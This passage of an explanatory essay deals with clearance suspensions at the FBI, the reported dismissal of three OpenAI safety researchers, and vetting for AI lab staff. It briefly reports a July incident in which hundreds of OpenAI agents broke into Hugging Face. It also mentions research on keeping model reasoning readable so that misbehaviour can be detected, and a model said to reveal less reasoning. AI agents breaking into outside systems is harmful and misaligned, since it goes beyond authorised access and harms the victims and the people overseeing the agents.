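Congress partly closed that gap. A 2014 law forbids agencies to use clearance decisions to retaliate against whistleblowers. It also requires a way to appeal a suspension as retaliatory once it has lasted more than a year, although the head of an agency can extend that period by certifying that a longer suspension is needed to prevent imminent harm to national security. While the case continues, the agency must let an employee who claims retaliation keep their government employment status "to the extent practicable". SEAD 9, a May 2022 directive, adds that the agency's own inspector general must be able to investigate the facts.

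### The Justice Department's missing route

The Justice Department had not provided this appeal. Its inspector general, Michael Horowitz (2024), found in *Notification of Concerns Regarding the Department of Justice's Compliance with Whistleblower Protections* that the department's policy let employees file a retaliation complaint only after their clearance had been revoked and a request for reconsideration had failed. Employees whose clearance was suspended could not complain of retaliation under the policy, no matter how long the suspension lasted.

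This mattered most at the FBI, where every employee must hold a Top Secret clearance. When the bureau suspends a clearance, it also bars the employee from its buildings and stops their pay until the case ends. Horowitz described one employee who spent about 15 months suspended without pay before the FBI revoked his clearance. The bureau took another four months to give him the information behind its decision. He asked it to reconsider, and he was still waiting for an answer after more than two years without pay.

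He should have been able to allege retaliation after a year under the 2014 law, but the department's policy still didn't allow it after two. The inspector general relied directly on the law to open a retaliation investigation anyway. An employee who read only the policy, though, wouldn't have known to ask for one.

According to FBI figures, 106 employees had their clearances suspended for six months or longer over a five-year period. On average, 527 days passed before the bureau reached a decision or the employee left. The average for all suspensions would be lower, because this group excludes suspensions shorter than six months. But the 527-day figure does not include any time spent waiting for documents and asking the bureau to reconsider.

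The department's policy required monthly reports on every suspension that lasted more than 90 days, which should have exposed these delays. But the FBI had stopped sending the reports, apparently during the pandemic.

Horowitz warned that a manager could misuse the process to push an employee into resigning. He did not find that anyone had done so, and he took no position on the merits of individual complaints. The FBI replied that alternatives to unpaid suspension would be hard to find, which is plausible in an agency where every job requires a clearance. The DEA pointed out that employees on unpaid suspension are still government employees, but Horowitz thought that status meant little to someone who had gone unpaid for a long time with no end in sight.

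The Justice Department accepted all four of his recommendations in May 2024. They called for a way to file a retaliation complaint once a suspension has lasted a year, written notice of that right, a chance to keep working where practicable, and a check on the monthly reports. The department said it was already rewriting its policy, and the FBI promised to amend its own rules and resume the reports. These commitments don't establish that suspended employees now receive the notice.

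In at least one case, the FBI acted within weeks of the memorandum's publication, restoring the clearance of an employee, Marcus Allen, and agreeing to give him back pay. The Washington Times (2024) reported Allen's statement that the suspension had ruined his family financially, and quoted his lawyer as saying that the memorandum was based partly on Allen's case. The memorandum doesn't name anyone.

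### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on whether people will still be able to read the reasoning that some AI models write before they answer, which can reveal that a model is misbehaving. Korbak had also been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of a July incident in which hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

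The investigation that led to the dismissals followed a 1 September report by the technology news site The Information, which said that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but showed less of its reasoning. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, which carries a Wall Street Journal account, reports that OpenAI began looking for the source within weeks. Its security team called the three researchers into meetings and asked them to unlock their personal phones. Balesni says the investigators suspected Ryan Greenblatt of passing information to the press. Greenblatt is an outside safety researcher whom METR had hired to help with the Hugging Face investigation.

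The security officers found that some of the researchers' chats with Greenblatt on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, were set to be deleted automatically. A week later, OpenAI called the three to separate 2 p.m. meetings and dismissed them. Korbak wrote in a post, reproduced by The Indian Express (2026), that a guard took his badge and walked him out of the building. It isn't publicly clear whether the three kept their access to OpenAI's systems during the week between the meetings.

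OpenAI says its investigation found that the researchers had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information, and it denies dismissing them for raising safety concerns. After they published a letter about their treatment, the company said it had also found a "significant breach of trust" beyond what the letter described. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) noted that the company gave no specifics.

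The researchers say they never received a written explanation of what they were accused of mishandling. They deny leaking to The Information or sharing confidential material with anyone outside the company, and Greenblatt denies giving confidential information to reporters. Korbak says OpenAI told him only that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, which was part of his job. He believes the real reason was his warnings about losing the ability to monitor AI models. Balesni says he had permission to speak to Greenblatt and removed company secrets from the proposal he shared.

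Both sides agree that OpenAI investigated and then dismissed the three, and that the three had contact with outside safety researchers. OpenAI itself had assigned Korbak to work with METR. The company says it hadn't approved the use of Signal, but that this wasn't its only reason for dismissing them. The main unresolved question is whether any of the three gave an outsider something they weren't allowed to share.

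The disappearing messages do little to show whether someone leaked, and the deleted chats can't clear anyone either. Suppose investigators start with a 10% suspicion that a researcher leaked, and that 90% of leakers and half of innocent AI researchers use disappearing messages. Finding such messages would raise the suspicion only to about 17%. These percentages are invented, but Korbak says the setting is a basic security precaution throughout Silicon Valley. If he is right, it does little to distinguish a leaker from a careful employee.

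According to Financial Express, Wang wrote that OpenAI had given her access to an executive's inbox for recruiting, and that she asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it. The department didn't, and the executive's messages continued to appear alongside her own on her phone. Nearly a year after the request, she opened a sensitive email by mistake. She says she reported it immediately and again asked for the access to be removed. By her account, OpenAI then told her it was dismissing her for repeatedly accessing the executive's email. The company told the Journal that it had no problem with the access itself.

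If Wang's account is right, quarterly permission reviews would have given the company about three chances to remove her access to the inbox before she opened that email. Her case also shows that promptly removing unneeded access protects the employee as well as the company, because the employee can no longer misuse it.

### Reasons and remedies for laboratory staff

OpenAI says it generally keeps employment matters private. There is a good argument for not making accusations public, because they can damage someone's career even if they later turn out to be false. That argument is much weaker as a reason for withholding a private written explanation from the person accused.

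A company may also find it safer to be vague about its reasons. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* reports that OpenAI dismissed another researcher, Leopold Aschenbrenner, in April 2024 over an alleged leak. Aschenbrenner said he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outsiders. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, thezvi argues that OpenAI looked worse because it had told Aschenbrenner exactly what he had done wrong. An agency that revokes a clearance can't simply avoid that risk, because the 1995 order requires it to give reasons.

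Most American private employers can dismiss staff without giving a reason, so a researcher who wants the decision reviewed usually has to show that the employer broke a specific law. California's SB 53, the law on advanced AI models, protects employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents when they report serious dangers to the state attorney general, federal authorities, or people inside the company with the power to act. That list doesn't include outside safety researchers such as METR, so the law may not protect an employee who warns them, even if it would protect the same warning to an executive.

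If an employee can show that a protected report contributed to their dismissal, SB 53 requires the company to prove that it would have dismissed them anyway. Federal labour law has a similar test for employees who act together over working conditions. Hunton's *Back to Wright Line* describes the practical question as whether the employer would have imposed the same discipline for the same misconduct without the protected activity. In the OpenAI case, it would help to know how the company treated other employees who used disappearing messages but hadn't criticised its safety work.

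*OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that 20 House Democrats requested some of this information in a letter to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on 29 October. They asked what the three researchers had shared, with whom, and whether the company had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns, and they wanted answers by 13 November. By late November, the press had apparently reported neither a reply nor a lawsuit by the researchers.

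On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other outside assessors. Korbak had feared that the company would use the dismissals as an excuse to stop working with METR. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the agreements but argued that they fell short of Altman's earlier pledge to give evaluators the same access as employees. One of the assessors, Apollo Research, can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

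The assessors will depend on employees being willing to talk. The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* quotes Wang as worrying that employees will be too afraid to tell auditors what is happening. A written rule on what staff may discuss with outsiders, and through which channels, would help. The three researchers asked for such a rule in their letter, and it would also make violations easier to prove.

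### Removing access before deciding guilt

Suspensions in both systems rest on an argument like this:

1. Some material would cause serious harm in the wrong hands, and nobody could get it back.
2. Finding out whether a person is guilty takes time.
3. A guilty person who still has access can take more during that time.
4. An innocent person can get the access back afterwards, with little lasting harm.
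5. The organisation should therefore remove access on reasonable suspicion and decide guilt later.

The argument that the harm cannot be undone is strongest for model weights, also strong for new research results, and weaker for methods the person already knows. The need for time is hard to dispute, since the Energy Department's review can take 205 days even when every office meets its deadlines. Linwei Ding's case supports the concern about what a guilty person might do in the meantime. The Justice Department says he downloaded stolen files to his own computer after Google had questioned him.

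Losing access can do lasting harm to an innocent person, even if an administrator can restore the account in a minute. An FBI employee earning $10,000 a month would lose about $173,000 over 527 days without pay. Back pay might eventually cover the salary, but it wouldn't recover a house sold in the meantime. The employee may also be unable to take other work. Kurt Siuzdak, a lawyer who represents many FBI employees, told the Washington Times that he knew of no case in which the bureau had let a suspended employee work for a private company.

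AI researchers would also fall behind in their field. If better methods kept halving the computing power needed for a given result every eight months, a researcher away for 527 days would return to find that the same result needed less than a quarter as much.

A longer suspension therefore needs stronger suspicion to justify it. In the earlier example, two weeks of restricted access cost $20,000 in disruption, a theft would have cost $10 million, and the restriction prevented half of that loss, so a suspicion of 0.4% was enough. At the same rate, 527 days of disruption would cost about $753,000. The restriction would then break even at a suspicion of about 13%, because a 13% chance of saving $5 million roughly equals an 87% chance of spending $753,000 on restricting an innocent person. A longer restriction might prevent more thefts, which would lower the 13% somewhat. But an employer that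 suspends someone on weak evidence should need better evidence to continue the suspension after a month, and even better evidence after six months.

A defender of long suspensions could argue that a leak is permanent too, and that stolen model weights could harm far more people than one lost career would. This is a strong reason to keep the person away from the weights, but not to stop paying them, because being paid doesn't give them access. Paying people who aren't working is expensive, and taxpayers may reasonably resent it, but the expense gives the employer a reason to finish the investigation. Under the FBI's arrangement, the employee instead bears most of the cost of a delay that only the bureau can end.

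The argument for temporary measures while guilt is being decided doesn't cover dismissal, which isn't temporary. Dismissal also gives the employer less reason to find out whether it was right. OpenAI presumably agrees that dismissal needs a finding, since it says it investigated thoroughly first. But the company investigated, judged and dismissed its own critics, and nobody independent has reviewed the evidence. A company could suspend a researcher's access immediately, keep paying them, and let an outside reviewer see the evidence before deciding whether to dismiss them.

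### When both systems apply to one person

AI companies increasingly have staff who work under both systems. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026), for example, describes OpenAI's existing contracts with the Defense Department. If an employee on such a contract holds a clearance, a decision under one system may have consequences under the other.

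If the agency revokes Dana's clearance, the contractor rule requires her company to deny her access to classified information, but it doesn't require the company to change her access to its own model weights.

However, one model can exist in both classified and unclassified versions. If the company trained a copy of its model further on classified documents for the contract, it would ordinarily have to treat the new weights as classified, because the model might reproduce parts of those documents. Dana would then have to lose access to that copy, but the company would still control access to the original. An administrator who doesn't check which version Dana uses could easily make the wrong decision about access. The contract may also restrict sensitive unclassified material, so someone should read the contract before restoring any access.

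The company's decision about the original weights should depend on why Dana lost her clearance. The agency may not have told the company, but Dana will have a letter with the reasons, and the company can ask to see it. If the problem is her brother's debt, the company might let her keep running experiments and remove only her ability to export files. If she refuses to show the letter, the company will have to decide with less information, but it shouldn't treat her refusal as proof of anything.

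Under the contractor rule, a company's senior manager, its security officer and the head of its insider-risk programme must all hold clearances. If one of them loses eligibility, the company must replace that person in the role or risk losing its own permission to do classified work.

If a company restricts a cleared engineer's access before the government acts, whether it must tell the government depends on its reason. The contractor rule requires the company to report *adverse information*, which includes anything suggesting that a cleared employee may be unable to protect classified information or may be an insider threat. The company must not report rumour or innuendo, and a change in someone's permissions doesn't by itself require a report.

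If Priya has moved to another project and no longer needs the weights, the company has nothing adverse to report. If it finds that she copied 300 confidential files to a personal account and lied about it, it should report her even if none of the files were classified, because her conduct raises doubts about how she would treat classified files. A single automated flag is a less clear case. The company should check the logs before reporting her, since most flags involve innocent people and a report could lead to her losing her clearance. But it can't delay reporting credible evidence just because its inquiry is unfinished, and it must tell the FBI about possible espionage.

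After dismissing Priya, the company must still report to the government that her employment has ended, along with any adverse information it knows about her. It would therefore have to describe what she did, even if it had told her only that it no longer trusted her. If the agency then moved to revoke her clearance, it would owe her written reasons and a chance to reply, so she could learn more about the accusation from the government than from the company.

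This also gives a dishonest employer a way to hurt a critic, since a report to the government can follow her to her next job. The ban on rumour offers some protection. The company could add more by having someone outside Priya's chain of command check the facts before the report is sent, as long as the check doesn't delay an urgent warning.

### Clearances or shared vetting for laboratory staff

Some people want AI laboratories to adopt clearances for their own research. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher whom OpenAI dismissed in 2024, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the laboratories closest to human-level AI would need protection against the most capable foreign spies, which would mean security clearances, close monitoring of staff and strict separation between projects. He thought companies could not reach this level of protection without the government's help.

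In 2025, Anthropic made a narrower proposal, asking the US government to speed up clearances for people in the AI industry as part of a plan to share more information about threats. A laboratory's security chief could then read an intelligence report about a planned theft, but working on the models would not require a clearance.

Clearances have advantages for a laboratory. Investigators can check records that a company can't, and they may know that a friendly recruiter works for a foreign intelligence service. Continuous vetting would cover Dana's colleague who can copy the weights but has never held a clearance. Staff whose clearance was denied or revoked would also get the written reasons and the review that Korbak, Balesni and Wang say they never received.

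Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025) that a secret project would have too few experts looking for dangerous flaws in its models and would concentrate power among too few people. Korbak, Wang and Balesni likewise argue in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that safety depends on close, trusting work with outside specialists. Their letter isn't about clearances, but a clearance requirement would make that work harder if the specialists had to wait months for approval.

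Nationality is an even larger obstacle. A laboratory that adopted the ordinary clearance rules would lose most of its foreign researchers, or have to keep them away from its best models. Some of them might then go to work for the competitors that the clearances were meant to guard against. In June 2026, export controls led Anthropic to briefly cut off its own foreign staff from its best models.

Clearances would also give the government power over who may work on advanced AI. An administration that disliked a company's safety warnings could suspend the clearances of the people who made them, and Horowitz's memorandum shows how long such a suspension can last. The security benefit is also uncertain. Chelsea Manning and Jack Teixeira both held clearances, and most known insiders became harmful only after passing their first checks.

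U.S. nuclear power stations offer another model. Private companies run most of them, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires those companies to vet anyone who can enter the protected areas without an escort. The checks cover identity, employment, credit, criminal history and psychological fitness. Foreign nationals can qualify. The companies share the results, so a worker whom one plant has rejected can't simply apply to the next. A rejected worker has the right to know the grounds, submit more information, and have an impartial person review the decision.

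Laboratories could apply similar rules to the people who can copy their most valuable weights and leave everyone else under ordinary company controls. If they shared a database, however, one employer's mistake would bar a person from the whole industry. Laboratories that set one up by private agreement might also break competition law by agreeing not to hire each other's former staff. A statute could remove that legal risk and set a deadline for reviews.

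Vetting at a nuclear plant is also simpler because it only has to keep dangerous people away from the reactor. Nobody needs to discuss the reactor's secret design with outside critics to make it safer. A laboratory scheme, by contrast, would have to distinguish a researcher who gave a training method to a competitor from one who told METR about a safety problem, and the companies may not be the best judges of that.

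Shared vetting would probably be most useful for outside evaluators such as Lena, who works with several laboratories. She could be checked once instead of being investigated separately by each company, and a suspension could close her accounts at all of them within the hour. Because a suspension could also stop her from publishing a critical report on any of them, she should get written reasons within a day or two and an independent review within a couple of weeks.
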